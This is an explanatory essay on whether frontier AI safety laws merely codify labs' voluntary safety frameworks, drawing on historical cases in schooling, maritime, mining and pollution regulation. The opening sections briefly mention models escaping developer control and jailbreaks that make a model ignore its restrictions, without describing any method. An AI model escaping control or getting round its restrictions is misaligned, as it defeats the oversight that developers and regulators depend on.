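# Will AI safety law only codify what frontier labs already do?

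## Frontier labs, their safety frameworks and the laws now in force

Frontier AI safety law regulates the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and three American states have passed laws since September 2025. A central duty for developers under the state laws is to publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. Several leading developers had already published such plans voluntarily, the first of them two years before the first state law. How much the laws change is therefore an open question, since they may only codify what the best-prepared companies were already doing.

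### Who the developers are and what they publish

Frontier developers, often called frontier labs, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The group changes as models improve, so each law has to set its own threshold. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. California and Illinois place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Only a handful of models had passed the American threshold by July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the state laws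 should cover many more models without amendment.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, which dangerous capability levels require safeguards, and what those safeguards are. If tests show that a model has reached one of these levels, the developer puts the safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

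Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version the company still listed as current in December 2026, commits Anthropic to maintaining a set of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, for models that pass one of its thresholds. That threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, screen users' requests and the main model's answers, though trusted users can get exemptions. Testers keep looking for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Security controls guard the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model.

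Other companies' frameworks vary widely in how closely they resemble this one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve that existed at the end of 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds (those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not), and only eight give conditions under which the company would halt development. Cohere's framework is largely about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but very different from the catastrophes that most of the others address. Knowing that a company has a safety framework is therefore of fairly little use in judging how strict the framework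 is.

### The voluntary stage, 2023 to 2024

The first pledges came before any company had a safety framework. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights against theft and insider threats. They would let outsiders report vulnerabilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, and tell the public what their systems could and could not do. They also committed to watermarks for AI-generated content and to research on bias and privacy.

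The pledges did not commit any company to a particular response if a test went badly. The administration presented them as a step towards rules. It was drafting an executive order at the time and intended to pursue bipartisan legislation.

Two months later, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which did tie tests to consequences. Anthropic dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that this first version paired each level of capability with the protections it would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

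A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general account of the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a good policy should settle:

- which observations would mean that it is unsafe to continue (limits)
- which protective measures are needed to contain the risk (protections)
- how the developer will catch early warning signs (evaluation)
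- whether it is prepared to pause if protections fall behind (response)
- how outsiders can check that it does what it promised (accountability)

The idea spread internationally on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East, Europe and elsewhere signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

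On paper, this went well beyond the White House list, but it left the companies considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach if they explained the change publicly. They could also withhold commercially sensitive details. The text provides for no penalty and names no body to check compliance.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve had published the promised framework. Six had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

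A lab can also publish a framework without fully carrying it out. In October 2024, after a year under its own policy, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, but the review was its own, and outsiders had little way to check whether it was complete.

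### The binding laws

Four laws now place duties on frontier developers. The dates for the American state laws come from Crowell & Moring. The EU dates come from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) and Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Law | Jurisdiction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement of those duties from 2 August 2026 |
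| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California | Enacted September 2025 |
| Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | New York | Enacted December 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026; duty to publish a framework from 1 January 2028 |

Congress has passed no equivalent federal law. The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based.

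The EU, California and New York laws clearly resemble companies' voluntary safety frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for those laws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### The 2023 argument over where voluntary policies would lead

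People who worked on these policies expected something like this from the start, and they disagreed about whether it would be a good thing.

METR hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a testbed. Good rules based on testing would have to settle many details, including which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections to require for which capabilities. Companies could try out answers faster than a legislature could. METR sketched a sequence in which a few developers adopt policies, outsiders compare and criticise them, and the developers learn by running the tests. Regulators can then draw on practices that have already been tried and hire people who have used them. METR did not think that regulation should simply copy the result, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. A month after publication, it revised its page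 to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, because readers had worried that it was suggesting this.

Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the policies, defended them on similar grounds. In Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he accepted that voluntary action was not enough, because some companies would never adopt a policy, oversight would be inadequate, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He supported the policies because he thought they would help later regulation. He argued that published policies give legislators information about existing practice, which can inform a rule or help to justify one. They also make the idea of serious precautions respectable and build up procedures that many forms of regulation would need. He would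 have had significant reservations if he had thought that the policies would make regulation harder. He also said that he was no expert on policy and had relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (Karnofsky 2023) that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause AI development under a global agreement. Since most people did not, he saw the policies as a compromise that could win over those who thought the danger distant or small, because they need only agree that certain test results would justify a pause. He also thought the best regulation would be very hard to design, and saw this as a reason to let someone make a first attempt and learn from its faults. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both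 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky acknowledged the main danger, that governments might decline to regulate or might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" and go no further. He thought the risk fairly low and worth taking. He expected legislators to treat the industry's arrangements as a minimum if there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted. Without that support, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be much better than none.

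The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the level of political support being fixed. A framework that persuades legislators that the companies are handling safety adequately could reduce support for a stricter law.

That was close to what Siméon Campos feared. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international standards bodies. Campos (2023), *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, compared the new policies with practice in older dangerous industries. His chief complaint was that the policies were built around capabilities instead of a tolerable level of risk. Nuclear regulators do set such a level. In the United States, a reactor design must keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy named worrying capabilities and described some outcomes as "unlikely", without saying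 whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could later show that the company had misjudged the risk. The policies also lacked a systematic search for risks that the companies had not thought of.

Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause. METR had suggested that a developer might reserve the right to keep scaling up its models if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other options. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities openly that its own work was no longer safe. Campos pointed out that every developer believes itself to be the responsible one. He argued that a clause any of them could sincerely invoke would destroy the commitment.

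He would have welcomed a very ambitious version of the policies as regulation. But he expected the companies to lobby for a weak version, and legislators to have trouble telling the two apart because the policies did not quantify the details that separated them. He expected governments to then lock in a poor framework, with little time left to correct it. He wanted developers to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in them that governments should not adopt them as public policy. He thought regulation should start from established risk management standards, although he conceded that experts from other industries considered the existing standards weak too. A commenter on Christiano's essay said the policies supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit.

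A commenter on Campos's essay identified the real disagreement between the two camps as whether writing the current policies into law early would make better laws easier to pass later. The commenter agreed that the policies were insufficient but considered this irrelevant, and believed early laws would help because AI's growing economic importance would keep bringing the subject back into politics. Campos thought there might not be time for a second round of legislation.

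Much of this depends on how safety rules have developed in other fields, and the 2023 essays offered little evidence about that. Campos asked for evidence of any field or industry in which a modest first framework had become much more ambitious within five years. He could think of fields where ambition had risen over time, but his example was aviation, where he said this had taken decades and a long series of crashes. Neither Christiano nor Karnofsky had offered an example.

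## What it means for a law to codify existing practice

A common description of California's SB 53, the first of the American frontier AI laws, is that it mostly wrote down what companies were doing anyway. Much of it "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow", according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank. Codification here means turning existing practice into a legal duty without demanding more than the leading firms already do. But people who say that a safety law only codifies may have any of four claims in mind:

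- Timing: the rule comes after the practice.
- Content: the rule demands no more than the leading firms do.
- Reach: the rule binds few firms that were not already complying.
- Effect: the rule changes little behaviour.

Each of these can be true while another is false. For example, the American law that required automatic couplers on railway cars followed a practice that some railways had adopted and many had not. California's legislators made a similar distinction in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), accepting that the major developers already published frameworks but saying that not all developers reported enough.

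### A law can follow a trend and still change it

Economists have studied American school attendance laws to separate when a law was passed from what it changed. *Do Schooling Laws Matter?* (Clay, Lingwall and Stephens, 2012) showed that states commonly waited until more than 60 per cent of children aged 5 to 17 were enrolled before making attendance compulsory. *Compulsory Schooling Legislation* (Landes and Solmon, 1972) concluded that the laws had not caused the rise in schooling, and most scholars accepted this for decades.

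Clay and colleagues re-examined the question using enrolment and attendance records over time from the 33 states that passed laws after 1880. The laws raised attendance by 2.6 to 3.9 per cent and enrolment by 1.1 to 3.6 per cent, they found. They attributed the older result to its method, which either compared states with one another or used only two years of data.

These effects are small, as expected when most children were already in school. But the laws made a considerable difference to the children they did keep in school. Clay and colleagues estimated that each extra year of schooling raised men's later wages by 11 to 14 per cent. The average effect across everyone a law covers can be small even when the effect on the few who were not complying is large.

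The school attendance laws that states passed before 1880 were much weaker. They had many exemptions and left enforcement to local officials, and by about 1890 the laws in at least eight states had no practical effect. Legislatures often strengthened them later. Michigan passed a law to little effect in 1871 and revised it in 1895, after which the state reported that thousands of children who had defied the law were coming to school. Campos asked in 2023 for a modest first law that would become more ambitious in five years. Michigan's law did become more ambitious, but it took 24 years.

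### An example with ten firms

Suppose the six leading firms in an industry of ten already test every new product for a certain hazard before selling it, and the legislature then makes the test compulsory for all ten. The rule came after the leading firms' practice and demands nothing beyond it, so the claims about timing and content are both true. The claim about reach is false because the other four firms have to start testing, and if they obey, the claim about effect is false too. A law can therefore add nothing to what the leading firms do and still change what the other 40 per cent of the industry does.

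The result depends heavily on which firms the law covers. If it exempts small firms, and the four firms that do not test are all small, the law binds only firms that already tested, and all four claims are true. Counting firms can also mislead, because the four might make 2 per cent of the industry's products or half of them, and careless firms could well account for more of the hazard than their sales suggest.

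A year later, inspectors find all ten firms testing. This perfect compliance rate is poor evidence of what the law achieved, because six of the ten would probably have tested without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states usually keep to their treaties with little enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. They compared the other scholars to a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

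Their alternative was to measure how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggested using either the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the earlier trend as a rough substitute. The two can give quite different answers. In the ten-firm industry, comparing against the situation when the law passed gives an effect of four firms. But if one more firm had been taking up the test each year, eight would have been testing two years later without any law, and the effect at that point is only two firms. The trend could also have run the other way. If one of the six leaders would have dropped the test to save money, the law affects that firm too, even though the firm changes nothing when the law takes effect.

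Downs and colleagues also argued that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff, the threat of two periods of retaliation was enough to hold both to a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a government enforcing a statute has better tools than a country retaliating against its neighbour. Still, if companies readily comply with a law that requires little of them, the same penalties may not be enough for a stricter one.

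### Practice as pledged, published and carried out

The example so far assumes we know which firms already comply. This is hard to establish for AI developers, because "existing practice" can mean what they have pledged, what they have published or what they carry out. Suppose all ten firms have pledged to manage a hazard, six have published a plan for doing so, and three of those six carry out their plans in full.

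| What the rule requires | Firms already doing it | Firms that must change |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge to manage the hazard | 10 | 0 |
| Publish a plan | 6 | 4 |
| Publish a plan and carry it out | 3 | 7 |

The strictest of these rules requires nothing that the firms have not already pledged, but it would change what seven of them do. Four of the seven have no published plan, and the other three, half of the firms with published plans, do not follow theirs. A rule that requires only publication would affect only the four without plans.

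It is easy to see that several AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline for publishing a framework, but harder to establish how many companies fully follow the frameworks they did publish. Brookings is therefore right to write that companies "claim to follow" the practices in SB 53. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on marking the origin of AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. A law on weight security could therefore match what companies had promised and still require a good deal of work.

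### *The T.J. Hooper* and the legal standard of care

American judges had to decide what counted as an industry's practice in a well-known case about tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater the day before. The three of their captains who testified had all heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the captains and neither worked properly. No statute required tugs of this kind to carry a radio.

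In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios because their use was almost universal. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had them. On appeal, in *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) also held the owner liable but denied that any such custom existed, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews. The judges disagreed about custom on the same evidence because Coxe counted the tugs that carried a radio and Hand counted the owners that provided one.

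Hand then explained why a custom would not have settled the case. Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Some precautions are so important that a firm cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else does too.

This principle was broader than the case needed. Some tugs had working radios, and Hand wrote that those who thought them necessary were right "and the others too slack". The decision required a holdout (a firm that had not adopted its industry's better practice) to do what others already did. The principle would also allow a court to require a precaution that no firm takes.

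Courts still rely on the case. Go Syfert's page *The Tj Hooper* lists 381 later citations from 89 courts, including a 2023 decision in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar. Judges generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. Medicine is a partial exception, since professional custom is still critical in most states to deciding whether a doctor was negligent. Even there, a Washington court held in 1974 that eye doctors could be negligent for not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, although standard practice did not require it.

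A court applies the legal standard of care after someone has been harmed, and can find that the whole industry was doing too little. By contrast, a statute that codifies industry practice sets a duty in advance for every firm it covers, at a level the leading firms have already reached.

### Incorporation by reference and technology-forcing rules

Incorporation by reference is a drafting technique that is easy to mistake for codification. An agency names a document that someone else has published, often a standard from a private body, and the document becomes binding without the agency reprinting it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, examined the practice in a 2011 recommendation. Agencies must name a specific version. When the publisher revises the standard, the agency has to amend its own rule to adopt the revision, which may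 require public comment. Some agencies avoid penalising firms for following a newer version that the agency judges at least as good.

A rule that names an outside standard codifies existing practice if the leading firms already follow that standard, but imposes something new if hardly any firm does. Legislators can also codify a practice without naming an outside standard, by describing in the statute what the leading firms do.

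Technology-forcing rules are incompatible with the content claim because they require something that no firm can yet do, or that none yet does in normal production. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), an electricity company argued that it could not meet Missouri's sulphur dioxide limits at its coal-fired plants around St Louis. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the Environmental Protection Agency could not reject a state's plan on such grounds. The Court explained that Congress had meant the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act to make polluters develop controls that might look infeasible at the time. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, had told the Senate that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Firms could still raise the problem elsewhere, and this company had already obtained one-year exemptions from state and county agencies.

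Many rules fall between these extremes. If only one of the ten firms tests its products, a law that requires testing adds nothing to what that firm already does, but the other nine must change. Whether this counts as codification depends on whether "the leading firms" means the single best firm or a larger group, and anyone making the content claim should specify which.

### Practices that firms adopt because they expect a law

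Even when a practice clearly came before the law, the prospect of the law may have caused it. Firms sometimes adopt a practice to prevent or soften a law they expect, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation, or to prepare for it. The order of events is then the same as in ordinary codification. Suppose three of the six firms in the example began testing only because a legislator had introduced a bill. The bill and the law together changed what seven firms did, but a comparison that starts on the day the law passed would show only four.

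The dates for frontier AI fit more than one explanation. Companies had reason to expect rules from the time of the White House pledges. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the predecessor of the narrower SB 53. In 2025, when binding rules were already a serious prospect, companies announced more than half of the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report* update counted. But the Seoul deadline early that year could explain the cluster without any state law, and Anthropic's first policy came before SB 1047. New evidence about what AI models could do may also have prompted companies and legislators to act at the same time.

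If firms that expected a law to cover them adopted a practice sooner than similar firms that did not expect this, or if firms dropped the practice when a bill failed, that would suggest they had adopted it because they expected a law. Companies kept announcing frameworks after the veto of SB 1047, which is some evidence that this bill was not the main cause. The evidence is only weak, because the companies could reasonably have expected another bill.

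### Why the historical cases give no base rate

The following sections cover historical cases chosen for their different outcomes, including private standards that became law, laws that forced holdouts to catch up, and laws that went beyond what any firm was doing. Because the cases were chosen this way, counting them can't show how often safety law follows industry practice.

Reading history more carefully would not entirely solve this. Historians tend to write about laws that provoked a long fight or followed a disaster, rather than rules that quietly copied an industry standard. Failed bills and practices that never became law are also easy to overlook. Legislators choose which rules to attempt, much as the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example choose what to play, so existing laws are poor evidence of how a more demanding one would have fared.

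To estimate a base rate, a researcher would need a list of laws compiled without regard to outcome, such as every safety statute one legislature passed over several decades, and a record of what firms in each industry did before each one passed. Individual cases can still disprove a general claim. If a law followed the practice of leading firms but still changed what the holdouts did, then following existing practice does not by itself make a law ineffective.

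## Why lawmakers and firms settle on what is already done

Legislators regulating a hazardous industry usually know less about it than the firms do, and they need enough support to pass a bill. Both problems are easier to solve if the law requires something leading firms already do. Those firms may also want such a law because it binds their competitors or takes the place of a stricter one.

### Information that firms hold

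To write a detailed safety rule, a government has to know which precautions work and what they cost. Firms learn this in the course of business. A government that doesn't know can ask the firms or hire people who have worked for them. American states did both when they regulated coal mines.

In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) examined whether large employers shaped American workplace safety law between 1869 and 1930. He found that many state mine inspectors had been mine managers or superintendents and sympathised with the owners' problems. Some later left for coal companies that paid them 50 to 100 per cent more. John Laing, West Virginia's chief inspector from 1908, owned several mining properties. A committee dominated by large operators drafted Colorado's revised mining law of 1913, which, according to a historian Fishback quotes, "largely codified their practices".

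That may still have been an improvement, since Colorado's inspectors had considered the original 1883 law wholly inadequate. Early state mining laws often targeted small mines, whose operators were less likely to know the customary precautions. These operators could learn the precautions from a law that copied the better mines' practices, and they also had to follow it.

The evidence for AI is thinner. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, quotes a report by experts whom California's governor had convened. The report cited AI companies' own reporting for its claim that dangerous capabilities had jumped. So legislators relied on companies for some of their evidence about the risks, but this does not establish that they copied the companies' safeguards because they had no other source.

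A government can also compel firms to tell it what they know. Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and summarise their risk assessments. Lawmakers' lack of information therefore explains a modest first law better than a modest second one, because the first law can require firms to report what lawmakers need to know.

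### Feasibility and opposition

If the leading firms in an industry take a precaution and stay in business, opponents of a law requiring it will struggle to argue that the precaution is impossible or ruinous. Firms that already comply also have less reason to fight the law.

California's two attempts at a frontier AI law fit this account. SB 1047 included outside audits and penalties for harms caused by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after resistance from technology groups and some of the state's members of Congress, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure, and Wiener's office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, but technology lobbying groups did. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, complained of "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship.

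However, the two bills differed in more than how far they departed from existing practice. SB 53 drew on recommendations from the governor's own expert group, which probably made it easier for him to sign. Some criticism of SB 1047 also concerned its form. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly out of date. A more flexible bill could have met this objection while requiring just as much.

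Existing practice is also limited evidence of what is feasible. It shows that the leading firms can meet a given standard, but not whether they could exceed it or whether a smaller firm could afford to meet it.

### Leading firms that want their rivals bound

A firm can profit from a rule that makes its own production more expensive if the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) made this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs* about an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. They wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

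Suppose a new standard costs the dominant firm $1 a unit and its small rivals $5. The rivals cut their output and the market price rises by $3. If the dominant firm sells as many units as before, it makes $2 more on each. But if customers can easily do without the product, the price might rise by only 50 cents, and the dominant firm would lose 50 cents a unit. In general, the dominant firm gains from the standard if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its average cost. It can gain even if its rivals stay in business, and it does not have to take losses first, as it would in a price war.

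A leading firm might also want its rivals bound because competition could push it into dropping precautions it would prefer to keep. This was a large part of Anthropic's (2025) case for SB 53, which it endorsed on 8 September 2025. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Without the bill, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A law would create a "level playing field" by requiring every covered developer to disclose. Anthropic also approved of the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models.

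SB 53 exempts small firms from its heavier duties, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its competitors. The cost of writing a framework and reporting on it is largely fixed, so it would weigh most on those small firms. For a large developer, publishing a framework is unlikely to cost enough to affect its prices. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition, or even to be accused of it.

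Anthropic's motive is still hard to establish from its position alone. It wanted future rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and worried that the law's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Since Anthropic already published a lot about its testing, more detailed disclosure would probably be less of a burden for it than for a more secretive rival. But a company worried about a race to cut corners would ask for the same things. Anthropic described an incentive to cut back, though it cited no developer that had done so. Its argument is also stronger for disclosure than for the safeguards themselves, because a company can reduce its safeguards and fully disclose the reduction.

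### Whether large employers shaped workplace safety law

Fishback's study offers a way to distinguish firms that want a law from firms that resist one, because his three hypotheses predict different patterns across American states. He compared states by the average number of workers per factory or mine, and asked whether those with larger employers passed safety laws sooner, made them broader, and spent more on enforcing them.

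| Hypothesis | Adoption where employers are larger | Enforcement budget | Breadth of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers impose rules on large employers | Earlier | Uncertain | Broader |
| Large employers resist | Later | Smaller | Narrower |
| Large employers raise rivals' costs | Earlier | Larger | Broader |

Fishback controlled for the size of each state's industry, the strength of its unions and, in the analysis of when states first passed laws, whether the state was in the South. States with larger manufacturing establishments acted earlier. A state with about five more workers per establishment, a typical difference between states, was about 31 per cent more likely in any given year to create its first labour bureau and about 28 per cent more likely to introduce factory inspectors, although the second estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

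This is evidence against the view that large manufacturers successfully blocked early laws. It fits both of the other hypotheses, and Fishback lacked the complete data on enforcement or breadth in manufacturing that he needed to choose between them. For the inspection laws, he leaned towards the hypothesis about raising rivals' costs, because strong unions were not associated with earlier adoption, though one might have expected them to push for inspectors.

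Firms may also support a safety law to protect themselves against lawsuits, as employers largely did with Washington State's factory law of 1903. The state's Supreme Court had just ruled that employers could no longer escape liability by arguing that an injured worker had known of a danger, reported it and gone back to work. Employers then helped to pass the 1903 act, which allowed the state to inspect workplaces and certify them as safe. Several lower courts let employers with certificates use the old defence again, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In 1905 employers got the legislature to change the act's requirement from "proper" safeguards to "reasonable" ones, but this ultimately did little for them.

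In coal mining, by contrast, Fishback found no clear relationship between the size of a state's mines and when it passed its first mining law. He then scored the laws of 23 states in 1902, 1910, 1920 and 1930 by how many of 13 possible rules they contained, such as insulating underground wires and checking for gas every day. After he adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends, an increase of about 36 workers per mine was associated with about 0.4 fewer rules, but this result is statistically weak. He found firmer evidence that enforcement was weaker where mines were larger. The same increase was associated with 64 cents less in annual inspection spending per worker, in 1967 dollars. For comparison, most states spent less than $2 per worker in 1902.

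Large mines may cost less per worker to inspect, which would explain part of the gap. But state records also suggest that owners resisted and that enforcement fell mainly on miners. In West Virginia in 1910, 159 of the 163 people prosecuted under the mining laws were miners. Only three of the rules Fishback tested clearly reduced accidents: more visits by foremen, safer explosives, and a ban on riding coal cars. All three worked at least partly by controlling what miners did, so employers may have been using the law to enforce discipline they already wanted.

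Fishback suggests two reasons for the contrast. Mining laws covered a single industry whose owners were already organised against the unions, whereas factory laws covered many industries with different interests. Factories also employed women and children, and it was easier to win political support for protecting them. Large manufacturers that had stopped employing them could join reformers in backing rules that raised costs for competitors that still did.

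This explanation is plausible but untested, since there are only two industries to compare. If he is right about organisation, frontier AI is closer to coal, because the laws cover a few companies in one industry and those companies can easily coordinate. Codified practice could then be the most the companies were willing to accept, rather than something they wanted to impose on others.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

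Firms can also act before any law exists. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this pre-emptive self-regulation in three stages in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000). First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, and if they do, both sides lobby over how strict it should be. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods.

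In the model, people campaign for a law only if its benefits to them would outweigh the time and money it takes to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. Firms can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily doing only part of what it would have required.

For example, a factory might emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Residents value a cut of *Z* tonnes at (2*Z* − *Z*²/100) million dollars, so each extra tonne cut is worth slightly less to them than the last. They could win a law requiring a cut of 50 tonnes, which they value at $75 million, but the campaign would cost them $24 million.

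| Voluntary cut | Value to residents | Extra value from the law | Net gain from campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tonnes | $0 | $75 million | $51 million |
| 20 tonnes | $36 million | $39 million | $15 million |
| 30 tonnes | $51 million | $24 million | $0 |
| 40 tonnes | $64 million | $11 million | −$13 million |

The factory has to cut at least 30 tonnes to avoid a campaign. If each tonne costs it $1 million, it spends $30 million instead of the $50 million that the law would have cost, and it also saves its own lobbying expenses. The factory would have to cut 40 tonnes if campaigning cost only $11 million, but it would cut nothing if campaigning cost more than $75 million.

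The example holds the law fixed at 50 tonnes. In the full model, each tonne cut voluntarily usually reduces what the law adds by less than a tonne, so a factory that had already cut 30 tonnes might end up cutting 60 in total if residents campaigned anyway. The factory therefore has to volunteer more than in the example to keep them from campaigning. When campaigning is very cheap, the necessary cut can cost more than the law would, and the factory does better to volunteer nothing and fight. A rising threat of regulation therefore increases voluntary effort only up to a point.

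Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when pre-emption succeeds, both firms and consumers are better off than if firms had volunteered nothing and consumers had fought for a law. This holds if one side's lobbying does not greatly change how effective the other's is. A later theoretical paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, is less favourable and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

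Three of the model's assumptions matter for AI. First, it assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because the firm builds it into its equipment. Otherwise the firm could withdraw its promise once consumers had given up on a law, so the promise would be worth little to them. A safety framework is much easier to change than a factory. Second, the model assumes that firms are identical, which rules out attempts to raise rivals' costs. The third assumption is about whether firms can coordinate. If they cannot, each would like the others to make the effort, so they can prevent a law in fewer situations than a coordinated industry could.

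### Evidence from toxic emissions and opinion experiments

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992 although the chemicals were unregulated. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution could itself affect membership, they used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. In states with one more member per thousand residents, releases per dollar of output were lower by about 5 per cent of the average. States with more members also reduced their releases more over the period.

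This supports the model, but members of conservation groups can put pressure on a company in other ways, for instance as customers or neighbours. Investors may have mattered too. Emissions fell after federal law made companies report their releases, and Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies' share prices dropped when the first figures came out. The companies with the largest drops later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Without data from before the reporting law, nobody can establish how much of the decline in emissions came from fear of further regulation.

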